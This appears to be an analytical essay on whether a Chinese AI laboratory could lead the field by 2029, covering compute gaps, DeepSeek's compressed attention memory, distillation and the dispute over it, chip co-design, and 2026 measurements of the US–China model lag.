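Lin's claim that the rich have little incentive to economise is doubtful. Cutting OpenAI's 2025 compute bill by a tenth would have saved about $1.6 billion, more than twice what MiniMax and Zhipu together spent on compute that year. Tang Jie argued on the same panel that innovation comes when a field has attracted huge investment and efficiency becomes the bottleneck, which describes OpenAI's situation at least as well as Zhipu's.

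Lin's remark about waste is hard to test, because a failed experiment can still show researchers what to avoid. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute on models it released than OpenAI did, which fits Lin's picture of a frugal laboratory. Zhipu's share was close to OpenAI's.

### DeepSeek's compressed memory

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in May 2024, is one product of this kind of economising. It reduces the memory a Transformer needs while generating text.

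A Transformer writes one token at a time. A mechanism called attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones. It uses two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries its content. Recomputing these lists at every step would take too long, so the software stores them. The number of stored lists grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read all of them to produce each token.

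DeepSeek-V2 makes 128 of these comparisons in parallel in each of its layers, with keys and values of 128 numbers each. A standard Transformer of that shape would store 2 × 128 × 128, or 32,768, numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method works differently:

1. The model multiplies its representation of each token by a matrix learned in training, which compresses it to 512 numbers.
2. The software stores those 512 numbers and another 64 that help record the token's position.
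3. Other learned matrices can expand the 512 numbers into keys and values for all 128 comparisons.
4. Because these matrices don't change after training, the software can merge them with neighbouring steps and never has to write out the full keys and values.

The store shrinks from 32,768 numbers to 576 per token in each layer, but the chip has to do more arithmetic. Across the model's 60 layers, at two bytes per number, a text of 100,000 tokens needs about 7 gigabytes instead of 393. The larger amount would fill nearly five H100s.

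However, most large models of the time already used less memory than the standard design. Google researchers had published ways for several comparisons to share keys and values, and a model with eight shared sets would store 2,048 numbers, about 3.6 times as many as DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's method was a real advance, but one of the world's richest laboratories had been working on the same problem since 2019.

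At the January 2026 summit, Yang Zhilin presented a successor called Kimi Linear. Most of its layers replace the growing store with a fixed-size summary that the model updates at each token. According to ChinaTalk, it outperformed ordinary attention on long tasks and ran 6 to 10 times as fast. The gain is smaller for short texts, which need little storage anyway. Kimi Linear keeps DeepSeek's compressed memory in one of every four layers, so Moonshot built on a rival's published work, and any American company could do the same.

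Zhipu made a newer claim of this kind when it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models with two trillion to three trillion, The Business Times reported. Even if that is true, a model's size is only one influence on how much compute it needs.

### Three ways to offset a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) examines whether a laboratory can compete with rivals that have ten times its compute. The laboratory could invent better methods faster than they do, copy their advances, or train on their models' outputs. Each approach narrows the gap only if it helps the laboratory with less compute more than it helps its rivals. If a new algorithm halves the compute that everyone needs, the gap remains tenfold.

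Epoch AI accepts part of Lin's argument about invention. Scarcity encourages poorer laboratories to try risky algorithms that might save a lot of compute, while richer ones may stick to proven methods because a failed run costs them much more. But researchers also need compute to check that an idea still works at large scale, and some inventions, including the Transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Richer laboratories can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

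Epoch AI concludes that the richer side probably invents faster. It points out that OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, reasoning models and scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more compute. This record is some evidence that compute made the difference, but not proof. Google's first Transformers took little compute to train by today's standards, and both companies also had a head start.

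Other teams can copy an AI advance quickly. Within seven months, a small academic team with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its version used about half the compute and scored 80.3% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Several laboratories followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

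Even so, Epoch AI doubts that copying makes up for a tenfold gap. A laboratory that learns of a new method may still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader continues to improve during that time. If MiniMax and Zhipu could copy everything they needed, they would not have to use most of their research compute for experiments. Rich laboratories also copy, and the exchange may even favour American companies, since Chinese companies publish more of their best models and the methods behind them.

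Distillation is the only approach that Epoch AI thinks clearly favours the poorer side. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on about 800,000 of R1's answers, or roughly 4 billion tokens, which is very little by training standards. The table gives scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
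|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half of its score on AIME and GPQA. Epoch AI finds that distillation cut the compute needed for a given score by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH but only several-fold on GPQA, so a developer who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate the benefit.

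Broader comparisons also suggest a several-fold reduction in training. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens, but other improvements contributed to that result. Developers who use distillation still need large-scale trial-and-error training to build strong reasoning models, and American companies can withhold their best models.

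Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation cut the compute needed by two-thirds, for example, a tenfold gap would in effect be a little over threefold, and the sevenfold gap between the countries a little over twofold. But this applies only to matching existing models. Li asked about taking the lead, and a laboratory can't distil a model that hasn't been built yet. Distillation could still help indirectly if a laboratory catches up with less compute and uses what it saves for original research.

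### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is legal, and American companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' outputs can be used to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

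The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

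Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it had reasons to stress the threat. Claude seems to have mattered much more to MiniMax than to DeepSeek, based on Anthropic's own figures. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax more than 100 billion tokens and DeepSeek about 1.5 billion. MiniMax's total is enough to substantially improve the later stages of a model's training.

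Chinese researchers have also described the practice openly. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers explained how they used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had contributed too. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. The regulators defended it as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no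 firm commitments. In September, US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

American companies have so far done more than Washington to restrict distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. The measures mostly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, describes an experiment that shows why. A model Anthropic trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

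These defences make distillation harder but don't end it. Cutting a campaign of 100 billion tokens by 90% to 99% would still leave 1 billion to 10 billion. The 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for the distilled Qwen models fall within that range. Distillers can also move to American models with weaker protection. But the defences may already be having some effect, since one source blamed them for part of the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5.

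Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October Washington had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation and had not put the accused companies on its trade blacklist over it. The Senate's draft defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese developers, including Alibaba, or models that others had distilled from them. These developers would lose some customers, but the bill would not stop them from distilling American models.

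### Designing models and chips together

Lin's other hope was co-design, the joint development of models and chips that he regretted not pursuing with Alibaba's chip team in 2021.

The team had to ask him what models would look like in three years because chip designers fix the balance between arithmetic, memory and connections to other chips long before anyone runs a model on the chip. DeepSeek's compressed memory changes the balance a model needs, because the chip reads much less data and does more arithmetic. A chip with enough costly fast memory for ordinary attention would waste some of it on such a model, while a chip with less memory would perform poorly if developers abandoned compression.

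The lost opportunity was probably smaller than Lin's regret suggests. He could have correctly told the team that models would still be multimodal Transformers in 2024, but that would have left many of the team's decisions open. By the end of 2024, for instance, DeepSeek was doing much of its training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones and using only a small part of its model for each token.

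Alibaba has made progress on AI chips since Lin spoke. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company's chip unit, T-Head, released the software behind its Zhenwu chips as open source in July 2026. In September, T-Head unveiled the Zhenwu V900, which it says has three times the performance of the previous chip, the M890. *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026) reports that the V900 has 216 gigabytes of memory and handles 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. T-Head says that more than 1,000 of the chips can work as a single system and that a cluster could contain up to 500,000.

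Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026). That claim is hard to check because even a theoretical figure for the chip's speed was unavailable, as Downing (2026) notes in *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator*. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can express the chip's speed in H100-equivalents. Mass production isn't due to begin until the first quarter of 2027, according to Zhang (2026) in *Chinese company unveils new-generation AI chip*.

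Eddie Wu told analysts in November that Alibaba had taken a more important step and was training its next Qwen model on T-Head chips. TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) doesn't specify which chips or how much of the training they handle. The chips are probably M890s or older, given the V900's production date. Training is harder than inference, and DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run for R2 on Huawei's chips. If Alibaba succeeds with a flagship model, it will depend less on Nvidia.

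Training a model on an in-house chip doesn't mean the two were designed together. Eddie Wu said coordination between Alibaba's chips and models would lower its computing costs, but large memory and short number formats would suit almost any large model, not just Qwen. If a chip still takes three years, one that Alibaba began designing around a future Qwen in late 2026 would arrive in late 2029, almost a year into the period Li asked about. Alibaba would also need a factory that could make enough of the chips.

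Rich companies use co-design too. Google has trained its models on its own chips for years, with far more money and better access to manufacturing than Alibaba. Co-design could make Alibaba's compute go further, but it would not give Alibaba an advantage that the richest American companies lack.

### Attitudes to risk

Lin and Yao Shunyu both thought that caution held Chinese AI back, though Lin meant the caution of wealthy investors and Yao mainly that of researchers. Yao said Chinese teams are confident they can master a method within months once someone has proved that it works. He said they are less willing to work on long-term memory or continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, because nobody knows whether the attempt will succeed. Yao had earlier named OpenAI when asked which company was most likely to lead a new paradigm in 2027.

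These were impressions, and Yao qualified his by saying that American laboratories might differ more from one another than from Chinese ones. He also thought much of the gap might be due to timing, since OpenAI had started this work in 2022 and Chinese laboratories in 2023. He praised DeepSeek for caring less about benchmark scores and more about what was right to do.

The spread of distillation fits Yao's description. Distillation is about as safe as AI research gets, because a stronger model can already do the task. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used about 5,000 answers from o1 to help train a Qwen model in 2024, warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original innovation, according to AsiaOne.

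But Chinese researchers have taken large risks too. Tang said that in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, his laboratory paused its work in two fields where it was doing well internationally to work on large models. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a new optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The optimiser doubled what the model learned from each token, but it made training unstable, and Moonshot had to develop a remedy. However, an American researcher had invented the optimiser, and Moonshot's contribution was to make it work at a much larger scale. Yao thought Chinese teams were good at this kind of work.

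Investors' behaviour in 2026 is harder to reconcile with Lin's claim. Zhipu and MiniMax were losing large sums when they listed, yet their shares had risen several-fold by April. In November TechNode reported that Pragmatik Labs, a start-up led by a former head of Qwen, had raised money at a valuation of $5 billion. But these investors were backing people and methods that had already succeeded. Lin's comparison was with Americans who funded electric cars while the roofs still leaked. It remains unclear whether Chinese investors would pay for research that unproven.

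Some of the caution may come from the shortage of compute. Tang said a failed bet could set his company back half a year. OpenAI can pursue several uncertain ideas at once and survive the failure of most of them, while a laboratory with enough compute for only one or two large training runs a year has good reason to choose a method already known to work. Epoch AI's argument that scarcity encourages risky experiments is probably right for ideas that researchers can test with little compute, such as a new form of attention, but it is less convincing for ideas that take a full-sized run to test.

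## The 20% estimate and the gap between models since January

The best Chinese models spent most of 2026 between two and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and how. Most measures show the gap narrowing until October. It then widened in November, when Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. These measurements don't establish whether 20% was a good estimate, because Li asked which company would be ahead between 2029 and 2031, and a company can stay a few months behind for years without taking the lead.

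### What counts as leading

In ChinaTalk's translation, Li first asked about the world's "most advanced" AI company and later about the "leading" one, without defining either term. The leader could be the company with the best model that the public can buy access to, the best model including unreleased ones, the most revenue, or the most important research.

Li probably didn't mean revenue, since "most advanced" suggests technology. A Chinese company would also find it hardest to lead in revenue, because China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. Research fits Lin's answer best, as he talked mainly about who had the resources to work on the next generation of models. But there is no agreed way to rank research, and fair judges could disagree about whether a new form of attention matters more than a new training method.

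The easiest test to apply is which laboratory has the best public model. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* uses a version of this test to judge a similar forecast. A Chinese laboratory would have to rank first on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena, where users vote on models' answers, or testing firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The result would have to cover broad ability and survive routine leaderboard updates.

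Even with an agreed test, a single outcome can't show whether Lin's 20% estimate was right. Forecasters often grade a probability with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. Lin would score 0.04 if an American company leads and 0.64 if a Chinese one does. Someone who had said 70% would score 0.49 and 0.09 respectively. A Chinese lead is 3.5 times as likely under the 70% forecast as under Lin's, and an American lead is about 2.7 times as likely under Lin's forecast as under the other, so either result would favour one forecast, but not decisively.

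### Leading once and leading on a given date

Suppose Lin had meant a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake every American one at least once. If the chance is the same each year, it follows from the total chance P and the number of years n:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

For 20% over three years, this gives 1 − 0.8^(1/3), or about 7% a year. Over five years it gives about 4%.

Li asked something different, because a company that overtakes its rivals can fall behind again before the date in question. Imagine that in any year when an American company leads, a Chinese company has a 12.5% chance of taking the lead, and that in any year when a Chinese company leads, the Americans have a 50% chance of winning it back. These rates are invented, but they produce roughly Lin's number:

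| Time from now | Chance a Chinese company is leading then | Chance one has led by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 years | 19% | 33% |
| 5 years | 20% | 49% |

Someone could therefore agree with Lin's 20% estimate and still think a Chinese company has an almost 50% chance of leading at some point within five years. A Chinese model at the top of the rankings in 2027 would be evidence against a very low estimate, but it would not prove Lin wrong.

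This reading also explains why Lin could give one number for a range of dates. If China had a steady 7% chance each year of overtaking the US for the first time, the chance that it had done so would rise from 20% after three years to 31% after five. The chance that China is leading on a particular date changes much less, because the Americans would often have retaken the lead.

The lead changes hands quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of model ability in October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed both on 9 November. A Chinese company that took first place might also hold it for only a few weeks.

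### How a short lag can last

Epoch AI estimated in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. This implies that the closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If both groups gained 2 points a month for five years, each would improve by 120 points, but the open-weight models would stay four months and 8 points behind throughout.

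On the same figures, the leader would gain 72 points in three years, so the follower would have to gain 80 to draw level, which means improving only about 11% faster. Over five years, 7% faster would be enough. That looks far easier than closing the compute gap, which would require China's total to grow four- to sixfold every year while America's tripled.

But how fast Chinese laboratories catch up depends partly on American ones. They copy methods that American laboratories have proved and, as the dispute over distillation shows, train on American models' answers. Both practices help less as the gap closes, and neither can put a company ahead. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. A Chinese company would probably need its own source of progress to make up the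 last few months.

### What the other panelists and later forecasters thought

Yao Shunyu called the probability quite high because, he said, Chinese companies quickly reproduce a discovery and then improve on it, as they had repeatedly done in manufacturing and electric vehicles. But he said China would need to solve its shortages of lithography machines and chip software, develop business customers who pay more for AI, and find more people willing to attempt something unproven. He thought leading a new paradigm might be the core problem still to solve.

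Yao and Lin therefore named many of the same obstacles but disagreed about the odds of overcoming them. The record of fast imitation that Yao cited is good evidence that Chinese companies will stay close, but weaker evidence that one will lead. Still, China's success with electric vehicles shows that imitation can turn into leadership once a technology matures.

The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported that Yao gave three to five years as a realistic time for China to catch up. In ChinaTalk's transcript, that period comes from Li's question, and Yao never offers it as his own forecast. The article may have merged Li's question with Yao's answer.

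Yang Qiang pointed out that the internet also began in the United States, and that China caught up and produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected China to do especially well in consumer products. This forecast is about using AI and could come true even if the most advanced models remained American.

Tang Jie gave no probability either. He acknowledged a gap in research, especially in company labs, but thought younger researchers and a better environment were improving China's chances. In a talk earlier that day, he had warned that the gap might be widening unnoticed because most of the best American models were closed. Testers can correct for this by paying for access to the closed models, and all the main measures of the gap now include them.

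State of AI's forecast that a Chinese laboratory would top a major leaderboard is the closest to Li's question. When its page was last updated, before the grading due in October, Chinese models had reached LMArena's top five, but none had taken and held first place. The forecast gives no percentage, and its condition is easier to meet than Li's because the laboratory could lose the lead again before 2029.

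Other analysts estimated the size of the gap rather than the odds of a Chinese lead. In July, Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research put it at three to six months, according to *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). The outlook had worsened by late November, when Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could be as long as nine months, citing export controls and the American crackdown on distillation. A nine-month lag would make a Chinese lead in 2029 less likely but would not rule one out.

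### How researchers measure the gap

Researchers usually start with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with known answers or automatic checks. They find the first American model that scored as high as a given Chinese model and count the time between the two. The result depends heavily on which benchmarks they choose.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, under a new scoring method, Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which scores only 3 points lower. An 8-point gap is therefore very unlikely to be due to measurement error.

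The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the models itself. It also uses a method based on item response theory, which estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a model rated 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model solves a task half the time, the stronger one should solve it about 91% of the time.

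CAISI (2026) found in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. The gap varied greatly between tests:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS AIME (mathematics) | 98.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
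| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% |
| ExploitBench (attacking software) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% |

In mathematics and science, all three models score so close to the maximum that the tests can barely separate them. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored nearly twice as high as GLM-5.2. CAISI keeps that test private, so developers can't train their models on its tasks. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on PortBench than Claude Opus 4.6, although Zhipu had placed it between the newer Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding.

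*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by roughly 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The gap may be smaller on public benchmarks because developers tune their models to the well-known ones, deliberately or by accident. Private benchmarks could also be harder or cover different skills, so the difference does not prove cheating.

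These choices can give the same model very different lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares open and closed models using the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, while CAISI found about eight. For GLM-5.2, it gives 3.4 months, compared with CAISI's six. CAISI's tests are probably the better guide to unfamiliar work because they include private tasks, but they don't cover many ordinary uses of AI.

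Epoch AI's own work offers some support for the larger estimates. Its staff gave six models 11 tasks from their jobs, and no model reliably met their standards. But Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks that suited the best closed models.

Two other choices affect the numbers. Most researchers compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The results are similar because the best open models have mostly been Chinese, but they exaggerate China's lag if a closed Chinese model is better than any open one. Some researchers also measure the lag at a model's release, which gives a fixed number, while others measure it as of today, so it grows by a day every day until a better model appears.

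### How the gap moved in 2026

Comparing each measure only with its own earlier result avoids most of these problems:

| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index, average lag | 3 months (before 2026) | 4 months (January–May 2026) |
| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, April) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June) |
| UK government, cyber skills | 6–10 months (most of 2025) | 4–7 months (mid-2026) |
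| Bloomberg Intelligence, difference in performance | 10–15% (average of previous year) | 6% (June) |
| Progress Index, lag when weights came out | 95 days (Kimi K3, July) | 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro, November) |

The gap narrowed on four of the five measures. The exception is the Epoch index, where it grew by one month and one point from the average lag of three months and 7 points that Epoch AI had found earlier. That increase is small, and it covers only the period up to May, before the strongest Chinese releases of the year.

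The Bloomberg Intelligence figures come from *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), which also gives a gap of 9% for May. The fall from 9% to 6% in one month probably reflects a single release, GLM-5.2, which reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents. Percentage gaps are also harder to interpret than gaps in months, because a 6% difference would be trivial on a test that every model nearly passes and large on one where progress is slow.

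Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concluded that the gap in model performance had effectively closed, according to State of AI. Results on CAISI's mathematics and science tests agree with that conclusion, but it is too strong for the whole year because PortBench still showed a wide gap in June, after the survey's conclusion. "Effectively closed" also doesn't mean a Chinese company had taken the lead.

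Cyber skills have attracted separate attention because governments worry about attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. UK AISI and CAISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* in July 2026. K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

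In October, Epoch AI found that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones on a version of its index that includes only cybersecurity tests. The top open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier, whereas the British institute counted from each open model's release, so the two results don't show that the lag grew between July and October. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

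### The main releases

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and its weights on 27 July. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire called it likely the most capable Chinese model. Demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot began running out of computing capacity and paused new subscriptions. This is a clear case of the shortage Lin described, though it affected a start-up that rents its chips.

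Alibaba answered on 3 August with Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to release the weights. In Alibaba's own tests, it was comparable to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released about eight weeks earlier. It became the top Chinese model for text on Arena, the leaderboard formerly called LMArena, but ranked below several of Anthropic's models. It came second in the world for images, behind a version of Fable 5.

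Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came closest to the lead. When it went on sale on 23 October, it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. By this measure, Moonshot briefly had a better public model than OpenAI or Google.

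K3.1 Pro did less well on other tests. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that it ranked first among open models but 13th overall on Agent Arena, which judges models by signs of success or frustration in real users' sessions. Several of the twelve models above it may come from the same few American companies, so Moonshot's rank among companies was probably higher. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just below Opus 5.5's 66.4% and well above GPT-6 Astra's 58.2%.

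The American companies soon pulled ahead again. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points above the previous record and higher than expected from Epoch's trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). By 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models on the Artificial Analysis index by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). It had trailed by 3 in October. Artificial Analysis occasionally changes the index's tests, so the new models may not account for all of the wider gap.

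Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max the same month without releasing its weights and claimed that it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Zhipu's account of GLM-5.2 was optimistic, which is a reason not to place Qwen4-Max on the scale based only on Alibaba's claim.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent comparison on a constant scale. It uses Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time. For each major open model, Raschka counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a public closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 led with 368 points and K3.1 Pro was the best open model with 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

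The lag was 64 days measured to 4 November, when Moonshot released the weights, and 52 days measured to 23 October, when customers could first pay to use the model. All three figures compare the same two models, but they range from under two months to just over three. Raschka also found that the best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. As Tang had said, American companies lead because of their closed models.

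If K3.1 Pro also matched Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, it would score 166, which is 8 points below Fable 5.2 and equal to the average gap Epoch AI found between January and May. The comparison is rough because the two indices use different tests, but it suggests that in early December the best Chinese models were about as far behind as they had been in the spring, after coming much closer in October.

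### Unreleased American models

These measures cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For example, Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and released it to the public on 13 October, so the model existed at least 13 days before it counted on a public timeline.

Private models make the true lag longer than the public one only if American companies hold theirs back longer than Chinese companies do. Suppose an American laboratory waits four months after finishing a model and a Chinese one waits a month. A public lag of two months would then mean a true lag of five. If both waited four months, the public figure would be correct.

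American companies may be waiting longer to release their models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The Progress Index's lag of two to three months therefore probably understates the gap between American and Chinese companies, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

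If American companies stopped selling their best models, the answer to Li's question would also depend on whether it counts only public models. A Chinese company could have the best public model in 2029 and still be well behind the best laboratory. Lin's 20% would then look too low if only public models counted, and perhaps too high if private ones did too. Chinese companies would also lose the chance to distil the strongest American models, so they could lead in public models while falling further behind the unreleased American ones.

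## Lin's departure in March and its link to the remarks

Semafor's *Chinese tech firms struggle to keep pace in AI race* (2026) reported on 6 March that Lin's departure from Alibaba "followed" his January remarks. That wording gives the order of the two events, which were 53 days apart, but not a cause. The best-sourced reports attribute his departure mainly to a plan to break up his team. But at a staff meeting hours after he announced his resignation, his colleagues complained that they were short of compute, which supports part of what he said in January.

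Semafor summarised Lin as arguing that Chinese firms were unlikely to catch up "because" meeting delivery demands had stretched them thin. That reason applies to China's position, but a hurried reader could easily take it as his reason for resigning. The item also cited his resignation and Baidu's falling profit as evidence of the challenges facing Chinese AI firms.

### How other outlets made the connection

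Other outlets also mostly mentioned the two events together. NDTV's *Alibaba Group's AI Head, Who Warned Of US-China Tech Gap, Steps Down* connected them in its headline but reported that Lin had given no explanation. Coinlive, a news aggregator, included his warning about American computing resources as background to the resignation.

Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* says that the remarks probably did not cause Lin's exit, but that people inside Alibaba would have noticed them and the publicity would not have made anyone's position easier. This is a reasonable guess about how companies behave, but the newsletter cites nobody at Alibaba who objected to the remarks.

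The detailed accounts from people close to Alibaba don't mention the January panel as a reason for Lin's departure. These include two articles from the business news service Yicai, and reports by the Chinese outlets LatePost and 36Kr that Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen's Tech Lead* presents in English. Chinese journalists may have avoided a politically awkward subject, although Caixin cited the 20% estimate in its profile of Lin. The profile treated the estimate as one of his views on the industry and attributed his split with Alibaba to other disagreements.

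### From the Qwen3.5 release to Lin's last day

On 2 March, the Qwen team released four small Qwen3.5 models for smartphones and similar devices. Elon Musk praised them on X, and Lin thanked him. Lin submitted his resignation the next afternoon, according to Geopolitechs. At 00:11 on 4 March, Beijing time, he posted on X: "me stepping down. bye my beloved qwen."

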